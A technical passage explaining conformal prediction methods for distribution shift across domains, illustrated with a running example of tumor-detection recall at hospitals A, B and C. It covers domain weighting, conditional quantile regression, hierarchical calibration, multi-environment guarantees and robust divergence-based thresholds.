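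Even the weaker conditions are hard to meet, because the right probabilities depend on the mixture. Suppose an image is equally common at A and B. It comes from B with probability 0.5 in an even mixture, but with probability 1 if all patients are from B. A fixed classifier can't output both probabilities, so it can satisfy the conditions for every mixture only if the hospital can be identified from each image. If images carried no information about the hospital, a classifier trained on equal numbers from A and B would always predict 0.5. The threshold would be 1.6, and recall would be 80% if all patients came from B.

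The first version's proof also assumes that scores within a domain are unrelated to the classifier's predictions. If this assumption fails, coverage can fall short even when the predicted probabilities are exactly right. Suppose half of the tumors come from each hospital, and B's tumors come in two equally common kinds. One kind is recognizably from B and has scores uniform on [0, 1]. The other looks just like A's tumors but has scores uniform on [1, 2]. B's scores as a whole are still uniform on [0, 2].

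A tumor that looks like A's comes from A with probability 2/3, so its threshold is 1.4. This covers all of A's tumors but only 40% of the B tumors that look like A's. The threshold for recognizable B tumors is 1.8, which covers all of them. Total recall is 0.5 × 100% + 0.25 × 100% + 0.25 × 40% = 85%. The batch version would use a threshold of 1.6 for all tumors and reach 90%.

#### Results on ImageNet

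Wang and colleagues tested their methods on ImageNet photographs, using groups of related object types as domains. They drew 100 test mixtures, most of them dominated by a few domains. For each mixture, they averaged coverage over 15 random splits into calibration and test data. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of coverage across mixtures for a vision transformer, a type of image classifier. The target was 90% coverage, and the score was one minus the model's probability.

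| Threshold | 26 domains, 3 classes each | 15 domains, 17 classes each |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 90.5% ± 2.6 | 90.2% ± 2.4 |
| Separate for each input | 91.0% ± 0.9 | 90.0% ± 0.5 |
| One per batch | 91.2% ± 0.6 | 90.1% ± 0.3 |
| One per batch, true proportions known | 91.2% ± 0.6 | 90.1% ± 0.3 |

The pooled threshold's average coverage across mixtures was on target, but its coverage varied several times as much from one mixture to another. In a test with a 95% target, the largest domain threshold reached the target in all 100 mixtures, but its coverage was far above 95%. Weighting by the domain classifier avoided most of this excess.

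These domains suit the method because the object in a photograph largely reveals which group it belongs to. Hospitals with similar scanners and patients would be harder to tell apart. Wang and colleagues also tried a version for calibration data without domain labels, which gives more weight to calibration examples whose features resemble those of the new input. Coverage again varied less than with a pooled threshold, but this version has no coverage proof, and its results depended on a tuning parameter.

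### Quantile regression for chosen groups and shifts

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, replace the single threshold with a function g(x) that varies with the input. The developer first chooses some features of the input, such as an indicator that is 1 for slides from hospital B and 0 for all others. The family of functions consists of all weighted sums of these features. For each new slide x and candidate label y, the method then works as follows:

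1. Add the new slide to the calibration data as if y were its true label.
2. Among all functions in the family, find the g that minimizes the pinball loss, which Joshi and colleagues also use, over these n+1 slides.
3. Include y if its score is at or below g(x).

If the only feature is a constant, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. With one indicator for each hospital, it gives essentially the separate thresholds of 0.9 for A and 1.8 for B. Gibbs and colleagues show that if one score is low enough for inclusion, every lower score is too, so the developer can search for the highest score that qualifies instead of repeating the fit for every possible score.

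#### Why it covers every chosen group

At the minimum of the loss, changing g slightly in the direction of any function f in the family cannot reduce the loss. Let cᵢ be 1 if the score of slide i is at or below its threshold, and 0 otherwise. Ignoring scores that lie exactly on the fitted threshold, the minimum satisfies

f(x₁)[c₁ − (1−α)] + … + f(xₙ₊₁)[cₙ₊₁ − (1−α)] = 0.

Now let f be the indicator for hospital B. The equation then implies that a share 1−α of B's slides, including the new slide at its true label if it comes from B, have scores at or below their thresholds. The fit uses the new slide in the same way as the others, so under exchangeability its coverage, given that it comes from B, is 1−α. Scores exactly on the threshold count as covered, so they can only raise coverage.

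For continuous scores, Gibbs and colleagues also show that coverage in a group that makes up a share p of the population is at most 1−α + d/((n+1)p), where d is the number of groups. With 1,000 calibration slides and five equally large hospitals, coverage at each hospital is between 90% and 92.5%. A randomized version of the method gives exactly 90% coverage.

Quantile regression allows groups to overlap, unlike separate calibration. Suppose a developer wants 90% coverage at each of five hospitals and in each of four age bands. Separate calibration would require at least nine slides for each of the 20 combinations of hospital and age band. Quantile regression needs only nine indicators, one for each hospital and each age band, and a patient's threshold is the sum of a hospital term and an age term. The guarantee then applies to each hospital and each age band, but not to each combination,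 such as the oldest patients at one hospital.

The input must include group membership, because the threshold depends on it. Yang and Jin note that if new patients' membership is unknown, a change in the mix of groups is generally no longer a covariate shift. A developer who lacks this information can use the union or MDCP instead.

#### Covariate shifts without target data

The same equation also gives coverage under covariate shift. If f is nonnegative, the method guarantees coverage of at least 1−α at a target whose density ratio w(x) is proportional to f, provided P(y|x) is unchanged. The weighted method of Tibshirani and colleagues needs a known or estimated w(x) for one target, whereas quantile regression covers every such target in the family with the same procedure.

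For example, suppose the features are a constant and the patient's age, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The method then has at least 90% coverage at a hospital where w(x) is proportional to age and at one where w(x) is proportional to one minus age, without needing slides from either in advance. It can therefore cover some unseen hospitals, but the developer must have reason to believe that their density ratios belong to the family.

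A very large family would not solve this problem. With at least as many independent features as slides, the fitted threshold can pass through every score, so every set includes every label. Gibbs and colleagues therefore add a penalty on complicated functions. Coverage is then no longer exact for the penalized functions, but one can use the fitted threshold to estimate how far coverage will deviate under a given shift.

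They tried this in 2023 on a regression task with data about violent crime in US communities, using the percentages of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents as features. Over 200 random splits, coverage was close to 90% when communities were weighted in proportion to each of these percentages, whereas a single constant threshold achieved this only for the average over all communities. They included age and income only in the penalized part, and for these they estimated low coverage in older communities and high coverage in richer ones.

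#### Later work on quantile regression

A simpler method fits the threshold function to the calibration data without adding the new slide. In a simulation by Gibbs and colleagues, its coverage was noticeably too low when the number of features was 5–10% of the number of calibration examples. Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction*, proves that the simpler method's guarantees for group coverage are minimax optimal up to constant factors, meaning that no method can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor. The two results are compatible because an error that shrinks at the optimal rate can still be substantial when data are scarce.

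*SpeedCP* (2025) speeds up a penalized version by computing the fits for many penalty strengths along one path. Its family of shifts depends on a low-dimensional summary of the input, which the developer estimates from data. Errors in this summary can enlarge the sets and change which shifts the guarantee covers, but the guarantee still holds for the family built on the estimated summary.

### Hospitals outside the list

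The union and MDCP guarantee coverage for the listed hospitals and their mixtures. Domain-classifier weighting is designed for the same mixtures, and quantile regression covers the chosen family of groups and shifts. None of these guarantees applies to hospital C. Recall at C is 45% under the union. A domain classifier trained on A and B must split its probabilities between those two hospitals, so C's slides get thresholds between 0.9 and 1.8, and recall is between 22.5% and 45%.

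With quantile regression, recall at C depends on how the developer codes the hospitals. If the features are a constant and an indicator for B, slides from C get A's threshold of 0.9, and recall is 22.5%. If the indicator is for A instead, they get B's threshold of 1.8, and recall is 45%. Both codings give the same thresholds at A and B, so the developer cannot use the calibration data to choose between them. A richer family of covariate shifts would not help either, because reweighting the tumors from A and B cannot produce C's highest scores.

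## Treating each domain as a random draw

Guarantees for listed domains do not cover hospital C, because nothing in those methods connects it to A and B. One way to connect them is to treat all three as random draws from one population of hospitals. A and B then provide information about C in the same way that calibration slides provide information about a new slide.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, call this assumption hierarchical exchangeability. The joint distribution of the data must stay the same when whole hospitals, including the new one, are reordered, and when slides are reordered within any hospital. Drawing hospitals independently from the population, then slides independently within each, satisfies both conditions. Ordinary exchangeability is more demanding because it also requires the joint distribution to stay the same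 when a slide from A is swapped with one from B. Such a swap would change it, because slides from one hospital usually resemble each other more than slides from different hospitals.

Hospitals can differ by any amount under this assumption. C may have a scanner that neither A nor B has, as long as C was no more likely than A or B to be the unusual one.

### Equal weight for every hospital

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, offer several methods for this setting. If an approximate guarantee is enough, they recommend pooling the hospitals' score distributions with equal weight. Let F̂ₖ(t) be the fraction of calibration hospital k's true-label scores at or below t. With m calibration hospitals, the threshold is the smallest t for which

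[F̂₁(t) + … + F̂ₘ(t)]/m ≥ 1−α.

Ordinary pooled calibration gives more weight to hospitals with more slides, but a randomly drawn new hospital is as likely to resemble a small hospital as a large one. In the running example, weighting the hospitals equally gives a threshold of 1.6, the same as equal shares of tumors did earlier. Recall is 100% at A and 80% at B, so the average meets the 90% target but B is still 10 points short.

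Even average coverage approaches 90% only as the number of hospitals grows, however many slides each one supplies. Lee and colleagues prove that, under hierarchical exchangeability, average coverage with m hospitals is at least (1−α)·m/(m+1). For a 90% target, this lower bound is 60% with two hospitals, 75% with five and 86% with 20. In simulations by Dunn and colleagues with 100 observations per group, coverage was below 90% when there were up to about 35 groups.

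### An exact guarantee for the average

Lee and colleagues correct this shortfall with hierarchical conformal prediction, which in effect adds one more hospital whose scores are all infinite:

1. Fit the model on some of the hospitals and keep m others for calibration.
2. Give each true-label score from calibration hospital k the weight 1/((m+1)nₖ), where nₖ is the hospital's number of slides. Every hospital then has a total weight of 1/(m+1).
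3. Give a score of infinity the remaining weight, 1/(m+1).
4. Compute the threshold from these weights as in weighted conformal prediction.

The proof also follows the one for weighted conformal prediction, with different probabilities. Each of the m+1 hospitals is equally likely to be the new one, and each slide in the new hospital is equally likely to be the one we have to classify. Coverage is therefore at least 1−α, and if scores from different hospitals never tie, it is at most 1−α + 2/(m+1).

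Neither bound depends on the number of slides per hospital. At α = 0.1, with fewer than nine calibration hospitals, the weight at infinity exceeds α, so every prediction set contains every label. A and B alone therefore can't provide a finite threshold. If half of the calibration hospitals were like A and half like B, the threshold would be about 1.96 with 10 hospitals, 1.78 with 20 and 1.64 with 100, approaching 1.6 as the number grows.

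Dunn and colleagues also propose picking one random slide from each hospital. These slides are exchangeable with a slide from the new hospital, so ordinary split conformal calibration works. However, this method ignores most of the data, and the result depends on which slides the developer picks. In one simulated dataset with 100 groups of 100 observations, the upper end of the 90% prediction interval varied between 1.6 and 3.6 over 1,000 repetitions of the random pick. Averaging the p-values from 100 random picks narrowed this range to between 2.4 and 2.7. Dunn and colleagues could guarantee coverage of only 1−2α for the averaged version. Lee and colleagues later raised this guarantee to 1−α for split calibration by showing that the averaged version is hierarchical conformal prediction on resampled data.

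Lee and colleagues compared the methods in a simulated regression task with an 80% coverage target. The table also includes double conformal prediction, which Dunn and colleagues proposed but found too cautious. It computes a threshold for each group at error rate α/2, then takes a high order statistic of those thresholds, again at error rate α/2. (An order statistic is the value at a given rank, such as the second largest.)

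| Method | Coverage, 10 calibration groups of 2 | Interval width | Coverage, 50 calibration groups of 5 | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight pooling | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| One example per group | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| Double conformal prediction | 89.4% | 5.75 | 96.3% | 6.34 |

Lee and colleagues also consider data in which each group is a single input with several independent labels, such as a slide that several pathologists have read. Here they bound the second moment of the error rate across inputs, which gives more weight to inputs with very low coverage. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) is a follow-up in the same setting about selecting examples instead of forming prediction sets.

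### From the average to each new hospital

A stricter target is 90% recall at each new hospital, not just on average across hospitals. Suppose for now that the developer knows each calibration hospital's exact 90% threshold, such as 0.9 for A and 1.8 for B. The rank argument then applies to hospitals instead of slides, with one threshold per hospital. Under exchangeability, the new hospital's threshold is higher than all m calibration thresholds with probability at most 1/(m+1), so the largest calibration threshold is high enough with probability at least m/(m+1).

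The larger of the thresholds for A and B is 1.8, which gives the union of their prediction sets. If the hospitals are exchangeable, a third hospital will reach 90% recall at the larger threshold with probability at least 2/3. Hospital C requires a threshold of 3.6, so it misses 90% recall at 1.8, a failure the guarantee allows. With five calibration hospitals the probability rises to at least 5/6, and a developer who wants at least 95% needs 19.

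With more hospitals, the developer can ignore the hardest few and use the ⌈(1−δ)(m+1)⌉-th smallest threshold to reach a probability of 1−δ. With 99 hospitals and δ = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest, so the four hardest hospitals no longer determine the size of every hospital's prediction sets.

These probabilities are averages over the draw of both the calibration hospitals and the new one. If the developer draws five easy hospitals, the largest of their thresholds may be too low for many others. For independent draws and continuously distributed thresholds, the share of all hospitals for which the largest threshold is high enough has a Beta(m, 1) distribution, which gives the last column of this table.

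| Calibration hospitals | Probability that a new hospital reaches the target | Minimum share of hospitals that reach it, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 22% |
| 5 | 83% | 55% |
| 19 | 95% | 85% |
| 59 | 98% | 95% |

When the target covers the recall of every label, and each label uses its own largest threshold across the hospitals, the failure probabilities can add up. With three diagnoses and 19 hospitals, all three recalls reach 90% at a new hospital with probability at least 1 − 3/20, or 85%. A single threshold high enough for every label at all 19 hospitals restores the 95% probability but produces larger sets.

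### Limited data within each hospital

In practice, the developer has to estimate each hospital's threshold from a sample. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, give a method that accounts for this:

1. Randomly divide the known hospitals into one group for fitting the model and another, of m hospitals, for calibration.
2. For each calibration hospital with nᵢ slides, take the ⌈(1−α)(nᵢ+1)⌉-th smallest true-label score as its threshold.
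3. Apply the ⌈(1−δ)(m+1)⌉-th smallest of these thresholds to every new slide.

With probability at least 1−δ, the prediction sets then contain the true label for at least a fraction 1−α of the new hospital's sample. The argument holds despite sampling error, because that error affects the new hospital's sample threshold in the same way as the others. The guarantee requires only that whole samples be exchangeable, so slides within a hospital may depend on each other in any way, for instance because several come from one patient.

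The guarantee applies to the new hospital's sample, not to all its future patients. If the prediction sets contain the true label for 90 of 100 slides, the hospital's true coverage could still be 85%. Sample sizes must be exchangeable too. If the calibration hospitals have thousands of slides each and the new one has 20, its sample threshold will vary more than theirs and may exceed theirs more often than the guarantee allows. Small calibration samples also make the sets larger.

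Duchi and colleagues tested their method on dopamine measurements, treating each electrode as a domain. They used five electrodes for fitting and calibration, with about 20,000 measurements from each. When they required the coverage target to hold for more than about two thirds of new electrodes, the method returned the entire range of possible concentrations. Five electrodes were too few to give a narrower range, even with roughly 100,000 measurements in total.

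To avoid dividing the hospitals into two groups, Duchi and colleagues also propose a jackknife version. For each known hospital, it fits a model on the others and uses that model to compute the left-out hospital's threshold. It then takes a high quantile of these thresholds and includes a label if its score under any of the models is at or below that value. The guarantee is the same, but combining the models can enlarge the sets. In their experiments, the jackknife was less conservative with five electrodes, while the split version did better at classifying animals with 50 camera traps as training domains.

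One very hard hospital can enlarge the prediction sets at every hospital. If the new hospital can label 20 or 30 slides, the developer can reduce this problem by dividing each hospital's scores by a measure of its difficulty, such as the 95th percentile of its scores on a few labeled slides. The developer then calibrates on the rescaled scores and multiplies the resulting threshold by the new hospital's percentile. In the running example, the 90% threshold is the same fraction of the 95th percentile at A, B and C, so exact percentiles would give C its correct threshold of 3.6. Percentiles estimated from 20 slides would be much less precise, and a hospital that supplies labels is no longer unseen.

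Even if the coverage target is met with 95% probability at a random hospital, the probability can be lower for some kinds of hospital. Duchi and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, a guarantee for each particular domain is essentially impossible with finite prediction intervals. But they obtain guarantees for chosen groups of domains by applying the quantile regression of Gibbs and colleagues to the domains' thresholds. For example, a developer could require the target to be met at 95% of university hospitals and at 95% of rural clinics, but would need about 19 of each for calibration.

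### Choosing the classifier as well as the threshold

The methods so far use the calibration hospitals only to set a threshold. A developer might instead search for a classifier that reaches the recall target at every training hospital. If the search is flexible enough, it can find a classifier that meets the target at those hospitals but misses it elsewhere, much as a model can memorize its training slides.

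*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* analyzes this risk with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. The usual theory considers whether a classifier is right or wrong on each example. Here, domains replace examples, and a classifier passes a domain if its min-recall there is above the target. A class shatters a list of domains if, for every subset of the list, some classifier in the class fails every domain in that subset and passes the rest. The VC dimension D is the length of the longest list the class can shatter.

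If D is finite, the number of training domains needed is of the order of

(D + log(1/δ))/ε².

With that many domains, there is a probability of at least 1−δ that, for every classifier in the class at once, the share of training domains it fails on is within ε of the share it fails on in the whole population. Halving ε requires four times as many domains, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% adds only about 4 to the numerator. If D is infinite, no number of domains is enough for every population. However many training hospitals there are, one can construct a population in which some classifier passes at all of them but fails at half or more of all hospitals.

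Choosing a single threshold for a fixed score is the easy case. Here D = 1, because any threshold that passes at the harder of two hospitals also passes at the easier one.

The paper then considers classifiers that use a linear rule to decide whether to include each label. With one input feature, D is at most twice the number of labels, because each rule is a cut-off in one of two directions, and for each direction, if the hardest domain passes, all the others do too.

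With two or more features, D is infinite unless one restricts how domains can differ. The proof constructs m domains that a linear rule can shatter, for any m:

1. Place all images on a circle. A line through the center selects half of the circle, and rotating the line moves this half along like a sliding window.
2. Give every domain slightly too little probability in the starting window to reach the recall target.
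3. List all subsets of the m domains, and assign each subset a short arc that the window will reach in turn. Each new arc brings exactly the domains in its subset up to the target.
4. At the other end, the window drops an arc that cancels the effect of the previous step. For every subset, there is therefore an angle at which exactly those domains pass.

Real hospitals are unlikely to differ in such a contrived way. The paper therefore also assumes that, for each label, the features have a Gaussian distribution in every domain, with a covariance matrix of the same shape everywhere. The means and the overall spread may vary between domains. With L labels and d features, a sufficient number of training domains is then of the order of

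L²(d + log(L/δ))/ε².

With probability at least 1−δ, every linear classifier that passes all of these training domains also passes at least a fraction 1−ε of new domains.

The number is finite because, for each label, a linear rule's recall now depends on the domain only through d+1 numbers, the mean's d coordinates and the spread. The rule reaches the target if the mean lies enough standard deviations inside the boundary, which is a linear condition on those numbers. Each domain therefore behaves like a single point in the ordinary theory of linear classifiers. The factor L² appears because ε, the permitted share of failures, must be divided among the labels.

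The required number of domains grows in proportion to the number of features and with the square of the number of labels. The theorem does not specify the constant factor, but if it were 1, three diagnoses, 50 features and ε = δ = 0.05 would require about 195,000 hospitals. Standard theory gives a faster rate, close to 1/ε, for classifiers with no training failures, but the same calculation still gives thousands of hospitals. These are worst-case figures, so a classifier may generalize from far fewer. The theorem also applies only to linear rules and assumes unlimited data within each domain. A developer with 40 hospitals who wants a guarantee would do better to fit the model on 21 of them and use the other 19 to choose a threshold.

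### Whether hospitals are random draws

The hospitals that supply data are rarely a random sample. A hospital is more likely to take part if it already scans its slides, employs researchers and can share data legally. The hospitals that buy the classifier may have older equipment and fewer specialists. If a fifth of the buyers are rural clinics unlike any hospital that supplied data, the 95% guarantee from 19 hospitals applies only to the other four fifths. The guaranteed probability for a random buyer is then 0.8 × 95%, or 76%.

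Twenty calibration hospitals may also amount to fewer than 20 independent draws. Suppose they belong to four networks of five, each with its own scanners and training, and the new hospital belongs to a fifth. If all 21 hospitals are exchangeable, the largest calibration threshold is high enough for the new hospital with probability 20/21, or about 95%. If only the networks are exchangeable, the new network contains the hardest hospital with probability 1/5, so the guarantee is 80%.

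Such problems are hard to detect with data from only a few hospitals. Hospital C is harder than both A and B, but under exchangeability this would happen one time in three. The probability that a new hospital is harder than all the known ones falls to 5% only once there are 19 known hospitals.

Experiments that divide one dataset's domains at random don't test the assumption either, because the random division makes it true. Duchi and colleagues chose their training electrodes and cameras at random, and *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* samples its training domains the same way. The domains in its pathology data are 43 patients from five hospitals, so success on new patients is weak evidence of how well the method would work at a sixth hospital.

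A developer can satisfy the assumption by drawing hospitals at random from a list of intended users and collecting labeled slides from each one. With 19 calibration hospitals drawn this way, the 95% guarantee would apply to a hospital picked at random from the rest of the list, but not to hospitals that join later or replace their scanners.

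## Widening the sets to allow for a bounded shift

If hospitals are random draws, the developer can limit how often a new hospital is harder than all the known ones, but not how much harder it is. The developer can instead assume that the new hospital differs from the known ones by at most a stated amount, and choose a threshold that works for every distribution within that range, including the worst case, however unlikely it is.

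### A margin in total variation distance

Let ρ be the largest total variation distance that the developer allows between the new hospital's true-label scores and the nearest mixture of the known hospitals' scores. The threshold then has to reach coverage of 1−α+ρ at every known hospital, for three reasons:

1. If every known hospital has coverage of at least 1−α+ρ, so does every mixture of them.
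2. The new hospital is within ρ of one of these mixtures, so its coverage is at most ρ lower, which leaves at least 1−α.
3. A lower threshold would not be enough. If coverage at B were below 1−α+ρ, the range would include a hospital identical to B except that a share ρ of its scores had moved from below the threshold to above it. Coverage there would be below 1−α.

In the running example, ρ = 0.05 requires 95% recall at both hospitals. The thresholds for this are 0.95 at A and 1.9 at B, so the developer uses 1.9.

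| ρ | Threshold | Recall in A | Recall in B | Recall in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 100% | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 100% | 95% | 47.5% |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Above 0.10 | Infinite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With ρ = 0, the threshold is the same as for the union of the hospitals' prediction sets. Once ρ exceeds α, more than 10% of the new hospital's tumors could have arbitrarily high scores, so no finite threshold guarantees 90% coverage for every allowed shift.

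Hospital C's shift is too large for the widened sets to be useful. Half of its tumors score above 2, and none from A or B do, so its distance from every mixture of A and B is at least 0.5. That is five times the largest ρ that permits a finite threshold.

### Ranges based on other divergences

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) developed this approach for a single source and a broad family of distances called f-divergences. Let r be the ratio of the target's density to the source's. An f-divergence is the average of f(r) over the source, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The total variation distance uses f(r) = ½|r−1|, the χ² divergence uses f(r) = (r−1)², and the Kullback–Leibler divergence uses f(r) = r·log r.

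Zou and Liu extended the method to several sources. Their range contains every target whose divergence from at least one mixture of the sources is at most ρ. Hospital B's total variation distance from the pooled data is 0.40, so a range around the pooled data alone would need ρ = 0.40 to include B, which would make the threshold infinite. Zou and Liu's range includes B even at ρ = 0.

They find the threshold in four steps:

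1. Replace each example with its true-label score. This cannot increase an f-divergence, so the target's scores are within ρ of some mixture of the sources' scores.
2. Suppose a threshold has coverage β in that mixture and z in the target. The divergence is then at least β·f(z/β) + (1−β)·f((1−z)/(1−β)). Let g(β) be the smallest z for which this expression is at most ρ. It is the lowest coverage the target could have.
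3. Find the β for which g(β) = 1−α.
4. Use the smallest threshold that has coverage of at least β in every source.

For total variation, g(β) = β − ρ, which gives the margin described above. For the χ² divergence, g(β) = β − √(ρβ(1−β)), or zero if this is negative. With ρ = 0.5, β is 98.5% and the threshold in the running example is 1.97.

Under the χ² divergence, β stays below 100% however large ρ is, so the threshold in the example never reaches 2.0. But no value of ρ gives a range that includes C, because C's χ² divergence from every mixture of A and B is infinite. A larger ρ protects against hospitals where high scores are more common than at A or B, but not against scores that never occur at either hospital.

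### Limited calibration data

With one source, Cauchois and colleagues correct for sampling error by multiplying β by 1+1/n. For total variation, this is equivalent to ordinary calibration at the stricter error rate α−ρ. At α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, a finite threshold requires at least 19 calibration slides instead of 9.

Slides from different hospitals are not exchangeable, so Zou and Liu bound the error in measured coverage at each hospital separately. For a hospital with m calibration slides, the probability that measured coverage differs from true coverage by more than ε at some threshold is at most 2e^(−2mε²). They add these probabilities over the hospitals and raise the required coverage to allow for both the error ε and the chance that the error exceeds ε. The developer can choose the ε that gives the lowest threshold.

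This correction needs a lot of calibration data. In the running example with ρ = 0.05, the threshold is finite only with at least about 1,600 tumors from each hospital. With 10,000 from each, the required coverage is 97.1% and the threshold is about 1.94.

For total variation, the developer can use less data by taking the union of the hospitals' prediction sets at error rate α−ρ. By the rank argument, average coverage is then at least 1−α+ρ at each known hospital, and the first two reasons above still apply. Nineteen tumors from each hospital are enough for a finite threshold.

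Zou and Liu tested their correction on the two simulations with noisier labels in which standard calibration had failed, and coverage was above the target at all six values of α. This confirms the theorem for shifts of a known size. They did no experiments on real data because they did not know how to set ρ. They argue that work on adversarial robustness has the same limitation, since its guarantees also hold only for perturbations up to a stated size. That is a fair defense of the theorem, but a hospital cannot use it without a value for ρ.

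### Letting every score move a little

Total variation treats a score that rises by 0.01 the same as one that rises by 10. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, separate small changes from large ones. In their range, every score may move by up to ε, and a share ρ of the scores may move anywhere. The worst-case threshold has a simple form:

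threshold = (1−α+ρ) quantile of the calibration scores + ε.

Setting ε = 0 gives the total variation margin. Setting ρ = 0 gives a range in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest distance d such that one distribution can be turned into the other without moving any score by more than d.

With ε = 1.8 and ρ = 0.05, this kind of range around B's scores is just wide enough to include hospital C, and the threshold is still finite, at 1.9 + 1.8 = 3.7. Recall at C is then 92.5%. However, the prediction sets list "tumor" whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 2.5%, compared with 17% under the union. The developer would also need to know that scores could rise by 1.8, and nothing in the data from A and B suggests this.

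Adding a fixed amount to the threshold can also widen the sets less than raising the quantile does. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out that a higher quantile barely changes the threshold when high scores are close together, but can raise it a lot when they are sparse. A Wasserstein margin adds a similar amount in both cases. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the Lévy–Prokhorov threshold to safe planning in changing environments.

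Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, with a 90% coverage target. They added random noise to every pixel and changed up to 5% of the labels. Standard calibration lost more coverage as the changes grew, while both their method and a χ² range kept coverage at or above the target. Their method's sets were much smaller than the χ² sets on the digits and about the same size on ImageNet.

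They knew the correct ρ in these tests because it was the share of labels they had changed. Choosing ε was harder. In theory, it is the size of the pixel noise times the largest rate at which the score can change with the image, but estimates of that rate were too loose to be useful. They used a rate of 2 throughout because it worked.

They also tested on iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs from camera traps, using cameras that had supplied no calibration data. Some combinations of ε and ρ gave 90% coverage with about 7 of the 182 possible labels per set. They identified these combinations from the labeled test photographs, so the experiment shows that a suitable range exists, but not how to find it in advance. They leave automatic estimation of both parameters to future work.

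### Estimating the loss of coverage with optimal transport

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* estimates the loss of coverage instead of assuming a limit on the shift. It uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into another. For real-valued scores, this equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions.

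The main bounds limit the total coverage gap, which is the absolute difference between calibration and target coverage, averaged over all α from 0 to 1. The tighter bound averages the difference between the two cumulative distribution functions over the calibration scores. The looser one multiplies the Wasserstein distance by the highest density of the calibration scores.

For the pooled data and hospital C, the tighter bound is 0.35, which is the exact average gap. The looser bound is the Wasserstein distance (1.4) times the highest density (0.9), or 1.26, which is useless because no gap can exceed 1. The average gap also doesn't reliably indicate the gap at any one coverage level. At the 90% threshold, recall at C is 65 percentage points below target, almost twice the average gap. The paper also derives bounds for a single α but finds them less effective for choosing weights.

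Both bounds need labeled target data, so the paper adds a version for unlabeled inputs. A classifier can compute a score for every possible label, and the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. The distributions of these lowest and highest scores therefore bracket the unknown distribution of true-label scores. A second version instead uses the scores of labels drawn from the model's own probabilities and of labels drawn uniformly at random. These two distributions usually bracket the true one, but not always.

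The paper's method then weights the calibration examples to make the bound as small as possible. The table gives coverage, with average set size in parentheses, for a target coverage of 90%. The tests used 300 labeled calibration examples and 300 unlabeled target examples. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and fog, at severities from 1 to 5.

| Calibration weights | iWildCam | ImageNet-C, severity 1 | ImageNet-C, severity 3 | ImageNet-C, severity 5 |
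|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% (24) | 78.7% (3) | 58.7% (3) | 29.8% (3) |
| Estimated density ratio | 80.3% (26) | 84.0% (5) | 71.7% (13) | 48.2% (29) |
| Optimal transport, lowest and highest scores | 85.2% (38) | 92.7% (18) | 89.4% (72) | 74.7% (151) |
| Optimal transport, model and random labels | 88.2% (46) | 94.8% (29) | 93.5% (123) | 84.0% (266) |

Optimal transport recovered much more coverage than estimated density ratios, but even with the best version, coverage was still too low on iWildCam and the most severe corruptions. A simpler method that enlarges the sets when the model is uncertain about the target images reached 86.1% coverage at severity 5, with sets of similar size. If there is little or no shift, the new weights can make coverage worse, so the paper advises checking for a shift first. As with any reweighting of A and B, recall at C would still be at most 50% with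 a finite threshold.

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) bounds the coverage gap at any α by √(2LW), where L is the highest density of the calibration scores and W is the 1-Wasserstein distance. The square root makes this bound loose for small shifts. If every pooled score in the example rose by 0.01, the bound would allow coverage to fall by 13 points, but coverage could fall by at most 0.9 points.

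Xu and colleagues use the bound mainly to guide training. They split W into a part caused by changes in the inputs, which they reduce by reweighting, and a part caused by changes in the relation between inputs and labels, which they reduce by adjusting the model. On six regression datasets, they report an average coverage gap of 3.2% and prediction sets 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method. The test distributions were unknown mixtures of the training domains, so these results do not apply to a hospital like C.

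### Choosing ρ

Data from hospitals A and B cannot show how far C's distribution is from theirs, so any estimate of ρ needs an assumption about how the new hospital relates to the known ones.

A radius that accounts only for sampling error does not provide this connection. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* sets the radius so that, with high probability, the range around a sample contains the distribution the sample came from. For slides from hospitals A and B, that distribution is the mixture of the two, so the range may not contain a new hospital's distribution.

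#### Estimated directions of shift

Cauchois and colleagues assume that future shifts will resemble the variation already present in the calibration data. Their main procedure works as follows:

1. Choose the smallest group to protect, such as a third of the calibration examples.
2. Draw many random directions in the space of input features. Along each direction, find the band of inputs with the lowest coverage among bands that contain at least this share of the examples.
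3. Raise the threshold until the worst band reaches the coverage target in most directions, such as 95% of them.
4. Find the ρ that corresponds to this threshold.

A faster version uses regression to find a single direction in which the scores rise. The resulting ρ also covers shifts in the relation between inputs and labels, as long as their divergence does not exceed ρ.

A 2020 paper tested these procedures on new versions of standard image datasets, which other researchers had collected by following the original process. Standard calibration had 88% coverage on the new CIFAR-10 images, against a 95% target, and 80% on the new ImageNet images, against a 90% target. The robust thresholds increased coverage on both without making the sets much larger. But a new hospital may differ from the known ones far more than these new datasets differ from the originals.

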